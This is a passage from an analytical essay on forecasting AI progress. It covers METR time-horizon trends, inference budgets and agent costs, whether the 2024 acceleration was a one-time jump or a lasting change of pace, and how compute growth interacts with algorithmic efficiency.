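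Later models also level off, but at longer tasks. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared generations of models on seven benchmarks. At larger budgets, newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder problems and did so more reliably. They didn't consistently need fewer tokens.

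On tasks that take many steps, such as rebuilding a large program, almost all of the gain requires both reasoning training and longer thinking. A model without that training gets little from more tokens, and a model with it still can't do the work in a few hundred words. Assigning a percentage of the gain to each therefore makes little sense. A forecaster can use the combined result and check that the models were given enough tokens to achieve it.

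In cybersecurity, a small token limit can hide much of the progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, then tried 50 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the higher limit raised the best models' time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper, with eight doublings for every five at the lower limit.

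The 50-million-token trend already includes the growing benefit of longer thinking, so a forecaster should not add that benefit again. Adding it to the 2.5-million-token trend is reasonable. The worst choice would be to measure old models with the small budget and new ones with the large budget, because the change in budget alone would then add an increase from 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings, to the trend.

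### Are longer tasks becoming less affordable?

Longer thinking could also make a forecast misleading by making each new record more expensive. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses METR's graph to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

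Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that unsustainable spending on inference was driving part of METR's trend. He warned that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newest models from the prices of o1, an expensive older model, and that the graph covered only a few models.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) argues that higher spending can reflect larger tasks. Suppose an agent spends $4 on a task that would cost $120 in human labour, and a later agent spends $32 on one that would cost $960. Spending has grown eightfold, but it is still about 3% of the human cost. If the later agent had instead needed $320, the ratio would have risen to 33%. Part of the progress would then have come from spending more for the same amount of work, which can't continue once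 agents cost as much as people.

AISI's data support the idea that larger tasks need more tokens. On its cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly as the time a human needs raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a human eight times as long therefore needs about four to eight times as many tokens.

The graphs in Redwood Research's essay use invented data, but Redwood later analysed real costs on METR's tasks. On tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon, recent models' successful attempts cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, and this ratio hadn't risen as horizons grew. Redwood also measured time horizons counting only successes that cost less than a fixed share of human labour. Horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with a limit of 1/4 of the human cost, a limit of 1/32, or no limit.

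The analysis also offers an explanation for Ord's much higher figures. He divided the maximum budget per task by the time horizon. But a model's horizon also depends on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget has to cover those too. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, although its median successful attempt on tasks of that length cost $1.29.

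This is better evidence than Ord's because it covers more models and uses the cost of individual attempts. But the costs are estimated from total token counts and average prices, and successful attempts may be unusually cheap. If half of all attempts fail and each failure costs as much as a success, the true cost per completed task is 6% of the human cost instead of 3%. Failures can cost more than successes, and including them noticeably raised the ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3. Even so, the ratio would have to be many times higher before cost became the main limit on these tasks.

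Ord's finding about Mock AIME can still be right. A contest question takes a person the same time whichever model answers it, so a model that uses 30 times as many tokens is still doing the same amount of work. In METR's trend, by contrast, the tasks get longer as models improve.

### How much progress remains at a fixed price?

The extra cost of a new result also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

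Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tested how much benchmark progress remains when spending doesn't grow. They combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used. Then they estimated how fast scores rose, first ignoring cost and then holding the cost of running the benchmark constant. They measured scores in log-odds and used the models that offered the best results for their price.

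Holding cost constant lowered the rate of progress on GPQA Diamond from 1.30 units a year to 0.68, so about half of the progress coincided with higher spending. On Mock AIME, the rate fell only from 2.6 to 2.2. The GPQA result depends on the choice of models, since controlling for cost made no difference among the seven models that had set records. However, seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from the effect of time.

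Cost matters little on Mock AIME in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, although Ord credited longer thinking with 92% of the gain. The results differ because Ord compared two models released a few months apart, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half. During that time, tokens became cheaper and models achieved more with each one. A model that cost $0.10 to run on the test could match what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. Developers first achieved the gain by using more tokens and soon found ways to deliver it for less money.

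Cheaper tokens let a model think for longer at the same price, so progress at a fixed price already includes some of the gain from longer thinking. A forecaster who extends the fixed-price trend and then adds a bonus for cheaper tokens counts that gain twice.

### What should a forecast hold fixed?

METR (2026) compares several ways to measure an agent's ability when its score depends on spending. Scores at a fixed cost per task are easy to compare, but they can understate what a model can do if its score is still rising at that cost. Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score avoids this problem, but that cost is undefined for any model that can't reach the score. For both reasons, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown used his 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* to call for evaluators to publish whole curves of performance against compute.

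If the forecast is about scores on a fixed set of questions, it makes sense to hold the cost per question constant. A fixed budget per task works badly for time horizons, because a budget that is generous for a ten-minute task may be far too small for a week-long one. Forecasts about which jobs companies will automate should therefore hold cost relative to human labour constant. This lets the budget grow with the task and matches the choice an employer faces.

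The cost should include everything the agent uses. In July 2026, METR tested agents on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR estimated that a 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. After more than $10,000 of spending, the budget at which people would achieve as much as an agent was between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Above that budget, spending the money on people would have produced more progress. METR thinks its setup was inefficient but doubts that a cheaper one would change the result much. On this kind of work, a forecaster can't assume that more spending will keep improving agents' results.

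Once the forecaster has chosen what to hold fixed, the amount to add for longer thinking depends on how the trend was measured. METR tries to give models enough tokens to reach their limit, so a forecast that extends its trend should add little or nothing for larger budgets. A forecast that extends AISI's 2.5-million-token trend to agents with 50 million tokens should add the gain from the larger budget. For the best current models, AISI measured that gain as 2.8 doublings, equal to about a year of progress at METR's pace since 2023. The forecaster should add it once, by raising the trend's starting point. Future models may gain even more from the larger budget, but the steeper 50-million-token trend already includes that increase.

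## Was the speed-up since 2024 a one-time step or a lasting change of pace?

A larger token budget raises a trend's starting point once. Forecasters disagree about whether reasoning models also gave a one-time boost or permanently sped up progress, and the right growth rate to extend depends on which is true. METR's time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 overall, but every 131 days from 2023 on. If recent models are ahead because of a one-time gain, growth should fall back towards the slower rate once that gain is complete.

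### A jump and a bend look alike in a short series

On a graph of time horizon against date, where each equal step up is a doubling, steady exponential growth is a straight line. After a shift in level, the line jumps and then continues at its old slope, a constant distance above the old trend. After a change in slope, the line bends upwards without jumping, and its distance from the old trend grows every month.

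A straight line fitted to data from both sides of a jump is steeper than the trend on either side. If release dates are spread evenly over T years and a jump of J doublings comes in the middle, the jump adds 1.5 × J/T doublings a year to the slope of the best-fitting line. Over three years, a jump of 1.8 doublings (a factor of 3.5) adds 0.9 doublings a year, which is the whole difference between METR's two rates. A single jump in mid-2024, with the same pace before and after, could have produced the 131-day doubling time. The effect is larger over a shorter window, and the same jump in the middle of two years adds 1.35 doublings a year.

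A one-time gain is even harder to recognise when it arrives gradually. If developers take a year to adopt a new training method, the trend line is steeper during that year, and only later data can show whether it stays steeper.

The two readings soon lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. If the speed-up was a one-time jump and growth has returned to one doubling every 196 days, the horizon two years later should be about 70 hours, or nearly two weeks of full-time work. If the faster pace is lasting and the horizon doubles every 131 days, it should be about 250 hours, or more than six weeks.

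If the speed-up was a one-time jump, a forecaster who uses the faster rate counts it twice. Opus 4.5 came out after the jump, so the starting point of 320 minutes already includes it, and the faster rate adds it again. A two-year forecast would be 3.6 times too high. If the pace has changed for good, using the slower rate makes the forecast too low by the same factor.

### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI dated the change with piecewise regression. In its usual form, this method fits two straight lines that meet at a break, tries many dates for the break and keeps the date that gives the smallest errors. In data up to the end of 2025, growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up less, by 40%, in October 2024.

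A fit made of two connected lines can represent a bend but not a jump. If the data contain a jump, the fit turns it into a bend, and it may place the break too early because the steeper line takes time to reach the new level. This could help explain why the ECI break comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One used two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, so it could show a jump, a change in slope or both. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and checked its predictions, mainly over the following six months. It then added the next release and repeated the test. This is a good way to choose a curve for forecasting because it tests each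 curve on data that wasn't used to fit it.

The two independent lines predicted best overall on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. They showed both a jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its exact size.

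We can estimate the jump from scores Epoch AI published later. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then the best non-reasoning model, scored 135.2. Epoch AI puts progress at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models. The 7.5-point gap equals 15 months of progress at the slower rate, or about six months at the faster one.

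### Did only reasoning models speed up?

Comparing 14 points a year with 6 makes the change look more clear-cut than it was, because the two rates cover mostly different periods. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the first 13 months, then by 10 points in the next 11 months, a rate of about 11 points a year.

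Non-reasoning models therefore seem to have sped up too, starting before the first reasoning model came out. Some of the faster slope may come from improvements that both kinds of model shared, with reasoning adding a jump on top. The evidence is thin, since GPT-4's score alone has a 90% interval more than nine points wide. But if this is right, a forecaster can't treat the difference between 14 and 6 as the yearly contribution of reasoning, or assume that growth would fall to 6 if gains from reasoning stopped.

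Epoch AI's fourth measure showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted the results best. It uses WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed recent RL training at such restricted conditions. If better pre-training had caused the whole acceleration, we would expect to see some of it here too. However, the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a real break.

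The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Forecasters therefore can't simply apply the faster rate to management or legal advice.

### How solid is the break in the time horizon?

The evidence for a break in the time-horizon trend depends partly on which tasks are used. On METR's original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval includes the long-run figure of 196 days, so someone using this suite could reasonably have called the acceleration noise. On the revised suite, the doubling time was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure.

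The scale may also exaggerate the speed-up in 2024, because Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and o1 had one of 39 minutes that December, so the frontier crossed most of that range within seven months. Models have since been on the part of the scale where difficulty rises steadily, so this effect can't explain the growth in 2025 and 2026.

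Errors in the human completion times are a less likely explanation for the speed-up. The doubling time fell by a third, from 196 days to 131, but in ErnestScribbler's check these errors changed it by less than 10%.

Even if we knew exactly when progress sped up, a regression on release dates couldn't show why, because RL, inference spending and reasoning tokens arrived together. How much each contributed matters for a forecast because each has a different limit. A company's total computing budget eventually limits growth in RL compute, while growth in inference depends on what customers will pay for an answer.

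### Why RL might have given progress a single push

The main argument for a one-time step is that developers first used so little compute on RL that they could multiply it many times without adding much to their total compute. They can't keep doing that once RL takes up a large share of the total.

Suppose RL compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute, and pre-training grows fivefold a year while RL grows 50-fold. RL gains a factor of ten on pre-training each year and catches up after two years. If developers then keep the two in balance, RL can grow only fivefold a year. Its growth falls from 1.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.7, even though nobody has cut spending. Any extra speed that progress gained from RL's faster growth disappears, but models keep the abilities they have already gained.

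In August 2025, some forum commenters thought this moment was close. One estimated that xAI had used almost as much compute on RL as on pre-training for Grok 4, and that the whole effect would put time horizons less than a year ahead of their old trend. Epoch AI also warned in 2025 that gains from reasoning training could slow within about a year. A lead of less than a year is fewer than 1.9 doublings. As the calculation above shows, a jump of about that size would be enough to explain METR's faster trend without any change in slope.

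Greenblatt thought the data fitted a single bump at o3. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that month, he forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years, faster than the old rate but slower than the recent one. At that pace, models would reach two-week tasks around the start of 2028.

METR's figures at the time supported him. The horizon had grown from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of about 204 days. But on the revised task suite METR published in January 2026, the same models have horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, a doubling time of 137 days. The apparent return to the old pace was largely due to METR's earlier choice of tasks.

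### What happened after o3

We can test the two readings by measuring the frontier's lead over the old trend, which is how much later the old trend would reach each model's horizon. After a one-time step the lead should stay constant, but after a lasting change of pace it should keep growing. The old trend in this table starts from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and doubles every 196 days.

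| Model | Time horizon | Old trend on that date | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 44 minutes | 3 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 52 minutes | 8 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 78 minutes | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 114 minutes | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 2.5 hours | 15 months |
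| GPT-6 Astra (by November 2026) | about 40 hours | 6.8 hours | at least 16 months |

The last row comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, which the table treats as a 50% horizon of 40 hours. We calculate the lead from the date of the update, and it would be longer if we used the model's release date.

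From April to November 2025, the lead barely changed, as we would expect from a one-time step. It then grew to well over a year. If a horizon estimate is off by a factor of two, the lead changes by more than six months, so no single row settles the question. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its lead could be anywhere from 7 to 31 months. The last row is also hard to compare with the others because the new suite contains longer and more open-ended tasks than the old one.

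Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is between METR's earlier figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, and well below the 170 days Greenblatt expected. With a doubling time of 170 days, starting from GPT-5's horizon on the revised suite, models would have reached 40-hour tasks in March 2027, at least four months later than they did. Starting from METR's original measurement, they would have reached them in July 2027.

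The ECI gives clearer evidence against a single step, because its recent scores are less uncertain. If progress had returned to 6 points a year after o3, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 154, or 156 at the 8 points a year that Epoch AI found before April 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. The best score rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, so growth hadn't slowed. Two strong models released in July scored about a point lower than Fable 5, but one month without a record isn't enough to suggest a slowdown.

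### Why Cotra's forecast looked too low by March

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. METR then estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which soon made her think her forecast was too low. Although 12 hours was only half her median, the horizon needed to double just once in the remaining ten months to reach it.

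The old pace would have been enough for that. Doubling every 196 days from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 38 hours by the end of December. The forecast therefore looked low mainly because the level had risen suddenly, and later growth could still be fast or slow. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain. A model exactly on the 131-day trend from Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of about 8 hours, well within METR's interval.

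Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure of about a work week is close to the top of her January range and well short of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because the suite is new, but it suggests some caution about raising a forecast in response to one model. If the latest estimate is too high by chance, a forecast that starts from it will be too high in every later year, and fitting a steeper slope to the same point makes the error larger.

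### Have new drivers replaced the first one?

These results rule out the simple version of the one-time argument, in which reasoning gave models a single boost and progress soon returned to its pre-2024 pace. But the gain from scaling up RL from a tiny base may still have ended as expected while other drivers took its place, since a series of separate gains looks like a steeper trend. Alternatively, RL may have sustained the faster pace because developers improved their methods and training environments. Public trends can't distinguish these explanations, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for RL.

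Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how another step might arise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written that spring, Todd noted that the model seemed to represent about six months of progress in only two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, though it was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested to him that it was about five times larger. An unusually large training run brings progress forward, but a company can't increase the size of its runs by that much every few months.

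Todd also considered chance, general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, and faster research with AI's help as explanations. He found chance and an unusually large run the most plausible. He thought AI's help was then too small to explain the result.

By November, AI-assisted research had become a more likely explanation for the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports METR's conclusion that several causes may have started the latest speed-up at Anthropic, but that AI's own contribution is probably the main reason it continues. If so, AI's contribution has already taken over from other causes as the main driver without a visible break in the trend.

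Whether the speed-up lasts affects how far ahead a forecaster can extend the current rate. A doubling time of 110 days is 3.3 doublings a year, against 1.9 at the old rate of 196 days. If the old drivers still deliver 1.9, newer ones have to supply about 1.4 more each year. A one-time gain can't do that for long, so the faster pace can continue only if other gains follow.

Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, after two more years at the current rate. If the newer drivers contribute for one year and then stop, it would reach about 1,500 hours, or less than nine months. If they stop immediately, it would reach about 530 hours, or three months.

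The current rate already includes the effect of new drivers of progress that arrived over the past two years. Extending that rate to forecast 4,000 hours therefore assumes that others will arrive at a similar pace, so raising the forecast to account for the next one would count it twice.

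## Are compute growth and algorithmic progress separate drivers?

Training compute (C), one of the drivers behind the current rate of progress, has grown four- to fivefold a year, and companies can't keep that up forever. Most forecasts based on effective compute assume that algorithmic efficiency (A) rises by a fixed factor each year, whatever happens to training compute. If that factor is three, effective compute in such a forecast would keep tripling every year even after training compute stopped growing.

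Some algorithms bring larger gains in larger training runs, so part of the measured algorithmic progress may come from compute growth. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so slower compute growth may mean fewer discoveries. Either way, a forecast that projects compute and algorithmic progress separately will be too high if compute growth slows and too low if it speeds up.

### Two ways to measure algorithmic progress

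The more direct method is to choose a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. The slope shows how fast the compute requirement falls. MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year comes from many such lines, which use Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Sixteen is the median rate, and 60 is a subjectively weighted average.

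Each line passes through only a few models, so a single pair can distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that compute efficiency improves fivefold a month, or about 244-million-fold a year. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this method on their own capability scale, they got rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

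The alternative is a statistical model that relates compute, time and performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues use this one:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the team compared models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Models in the same generation share a training recipe, so their differences should come from compute. On average, one OOM of compute raised capability by about 0.39 units. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would have taken 0.77 OOMs, so algorithms became about six times as efficient each year.

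The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on k. It is about 4-fold a year based on the LLaMA 2 models and about 20-fold based on the LLaMA 3.1 models, which gained less from compute, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. The team doesn't know why the two generations differ so much.

A forecaster has to take k, the effect of compute on capability, and the rate of algorithmic progress from the same fit. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The average k with sixfold annual algorithmic progress gives 0.55 units of capability a year, which matches the rate observed at the frontier. The LLaMA 3.1 k with 20-fold progress gives almost the same result, 0.54. But the average k with 20-fold progress gives 0.76, more than a third too high, because the 20-fold rate already compensates for the lower LLaMA 3.1 k.

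### Why the estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training only, 2012–2023, judged by text prediction |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | METR's time horizon, with some post-training |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Benchmarks since 2023, mostly pre-training |
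| The same team, lines through similar models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | As above |
| The same team, regression on compute and date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 | As above |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2 to 200 | 2023–2025, including post-training |

MIRI's range is for its overall guess of 20-fold for the coming year. The range for Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues comes from a later calculation with updated data and is much wider than the one they published.

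These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure covers a decade in which developers made little use of post-training. The newer figures rely on benchmarks, which developers now train for directly. MIRI measures how quickly other developers catch up to a level the leader has already reached. Those developers can learn from the leader's published methods and its model's answers. The leader has no such help, so multiplying its compute by a catch-up rate exaggerates progress at the frontier.

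In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, judges that algorithmic progress is around 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This figure covers all training, including post-training, so a forecaster who adds the gain from reasoning training would count it twice. Ho finds the figure hard to explain. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look that different. He suspects that better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the gap.

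### Gains that grow with the training run

A team at MIT published the main evidence for scale-dependence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* in November 2025 and has since revised its figures. The team tried to identify the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model keeps track of word order. Each time, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed prediction error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, would predict a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even after adding generous estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts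 designs, better datasets and better tokenizers (which split text into tokens), the total was about 76-fold. A factor of 290 in the estimated overall improvement remained unexplained.

The team then trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to about 29 million. Some prediction error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much compute reduced the rest by about 19% in transformers but only 14% in LSTMs, so the gap between them widened as the runs grew. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at one level of error and 29 times as much at a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the scale of 2017 training runs gives a factor of about 77.

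Another scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. Developers following a 2020 scaling law spent most of their extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla scaling law of 2022 showed that they should increase training data at the same rate as model size. This correction makes little difference in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but saves substantial compute in larger runs.

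For a notable model of 2023, trained with about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's extrapolation gives these gains:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small inventions could explain the difference.

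This result's main weakness is its extrapolation. The largest experiments used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the figures for 2023 lie about five orders of magnitude beyond that, so small errors in the slopes become very large. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860 instead of 3,360, even if the curves' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed the same. A well-tuned LSTM might also do better than these curves predict, because researchers have spent years learning to tune large transformers and far less time on large LSTMs. But the gap does grow within the range the team tested, and the two changes accounted for most of the progress in all its sensitivity tests. The evidence for scale-dependence is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiplier.

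### Counting a steeper curve twice

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. If a developer built a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute each time and no new ideas, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, according to the MIT team. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would stay at a constant factor of two, so algorithmic progress by that comparison would be zero.

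Both descriptions are correct, but a forecaster should not mix them. Effective compute grows 4.1 × 1.63, or about 6.7-fold, a year when measured against LSTMs, and 4.1-fold when measured against transformers. To convert effective compute into capability, a forecaster should use the LSTM's flatter curve with the 6.7-fold rate and the transformer's steeper curve with the 4.1-fold rate. Using the 6.7-fold rate with the transformer's curve counts the transformer's advantage twice, once in the growth rate and again in the slope. After four years, effective compute would be seven times too high.

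The 63% annual gain also disappears if the developer stops increasing its compute. A forecaster who treated it as a steady rate of algorithmic progress would expect it to continue, and would again be wrong by a factor of seven after four years. The error is smaller if compute growth only slows. If compute grew by half as many orders of magnitude a year, efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by 28% a year instead of 63%.

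Using the MIT paper's earlier figures, Forethought estimates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months since 2017, rather than every 7 months as it did while compute grew. Most of that slower progress came from one change, the switch to transformers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, isolates the 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale, which averages only about 9% a year from 2012 to 2023.

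The 9% figure is a poor estimate of how fast algorithms will improve if compute stalls, because it leaves out post-training and most of the gain from better data. Some inventions may also have a noticeable benefit only in very large runs, so developers with today's budgets might find improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought gives this as a reason fixed-compute progress could be faster in future than in the past.

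On the other hand, the scale-dependent share may be larger than 88%. The MIT team assumes that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold advantage, but Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute. It is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how that benefit changes with compute.

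### When compute also pays for the research

Whitfill and colleagues link the two drivers differently. In their model, an algorithm can bring the same gain at every scale, but finding it takes experiments, and experiments take compute. They start from the assumption that the time horizon depends on effective compute, C × A. They then use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

yearly growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

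E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments raise the growth rate of A, and β sets how much that rate falls as A rises and new ideas become harder to find.

For algorithmic efficiency (A) to grow at a steady rate as experimental compute (E) increases, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. A then gains λ/β orders of magnitude for every order of magnitude that E gains. If λ/β is 0.95, a cited estimate for OpenAI, a tenfold increase in experimental compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient.

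Next, suppose that each OOM of effective compute adds γ OOMs to the time horizon, and that compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate. Then

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything in front of the growth of compute is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. (All growth here is in OOMs or doublings a year.)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. If compute grows fourfold a year, or two doublings, algorithms add another 1.9 doublings and the horizon grows by about 1.8 doublings, close to METR's long-run trend. If compute then slows to one doubling a year, algorithms add only 0.95 doublings and the horizon grows by about 0.9. A forecaster who slows compute but leaves algorithms at 1.9 doublings expects the horizon to grow by 1.3 doublings a year. After five years, the forecast horizon is about 4.5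 times too long.

The model was tested on different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model family. Algorithms are the same within a family, so the horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute when both axes are logarithmic. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across four orders of magnitude of compute, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The test also covers only the link from training compute to horizon, so it does not show whether compute produces better algorithms.

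### How long would a compute slowdown delay progress?

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. The delay for 80% success on month-long tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown. The delays are also longer if compute brings diminishing returns, for which the Llama and Qwen data provide weak evidence. With diminishing returns, the delay for 50% success on week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

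Progress has already been faster than these dates imply. METR's November 2026 update put the best models' time horizon at about a work week, which is about two doublings short of a work month. Even at the old pace of one doubling every 196 days, models would reach a work month around the end of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown could still delay later milestones, such as tasks that take a year.

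The faster pace also raises a problem for the model. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute and horizons have both grown at constant rates, but METR's horizons have doubled about 1.5 times as often since 2023 as over the whole period. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to speed up just as much. According to the Epoch AI essay, however, capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, and better data is the more likely explanation. The model could still hold if companies' total research compute grew much faster than their largest training runs, but outsiders can't easily check this.

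A more basic objection is that algorithmic progress depends on research staff as well as compute. Whitfill and colleagues examine a version that includes both, with staff numbers growing at their past rate. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They also argue that the same investment pays for staff and compute, so hiring would probably slow as well.

The model leaves out AI systems that do research. In it, only experimental compute produces new algorithms, so algorithmic progress can't drive further progress while compute stays fixed. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out runaway progress from software alone, and that their forecasts hold only until such progress begins. Citing the projected delays as evidence against runaway progress would therefore be circular.

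The timing of a slowdown is uncertain too. In May 2025, Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow by about 2029. It estimated that AI chips took up about 15% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, so their share could double fewer than three times before they used nearly all of it. It expected AI progress to slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth did. The basic version of Whitfill and colleagues' model has no such lag, so the delays it projects may start too early.

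### Better data counted as better algorithms

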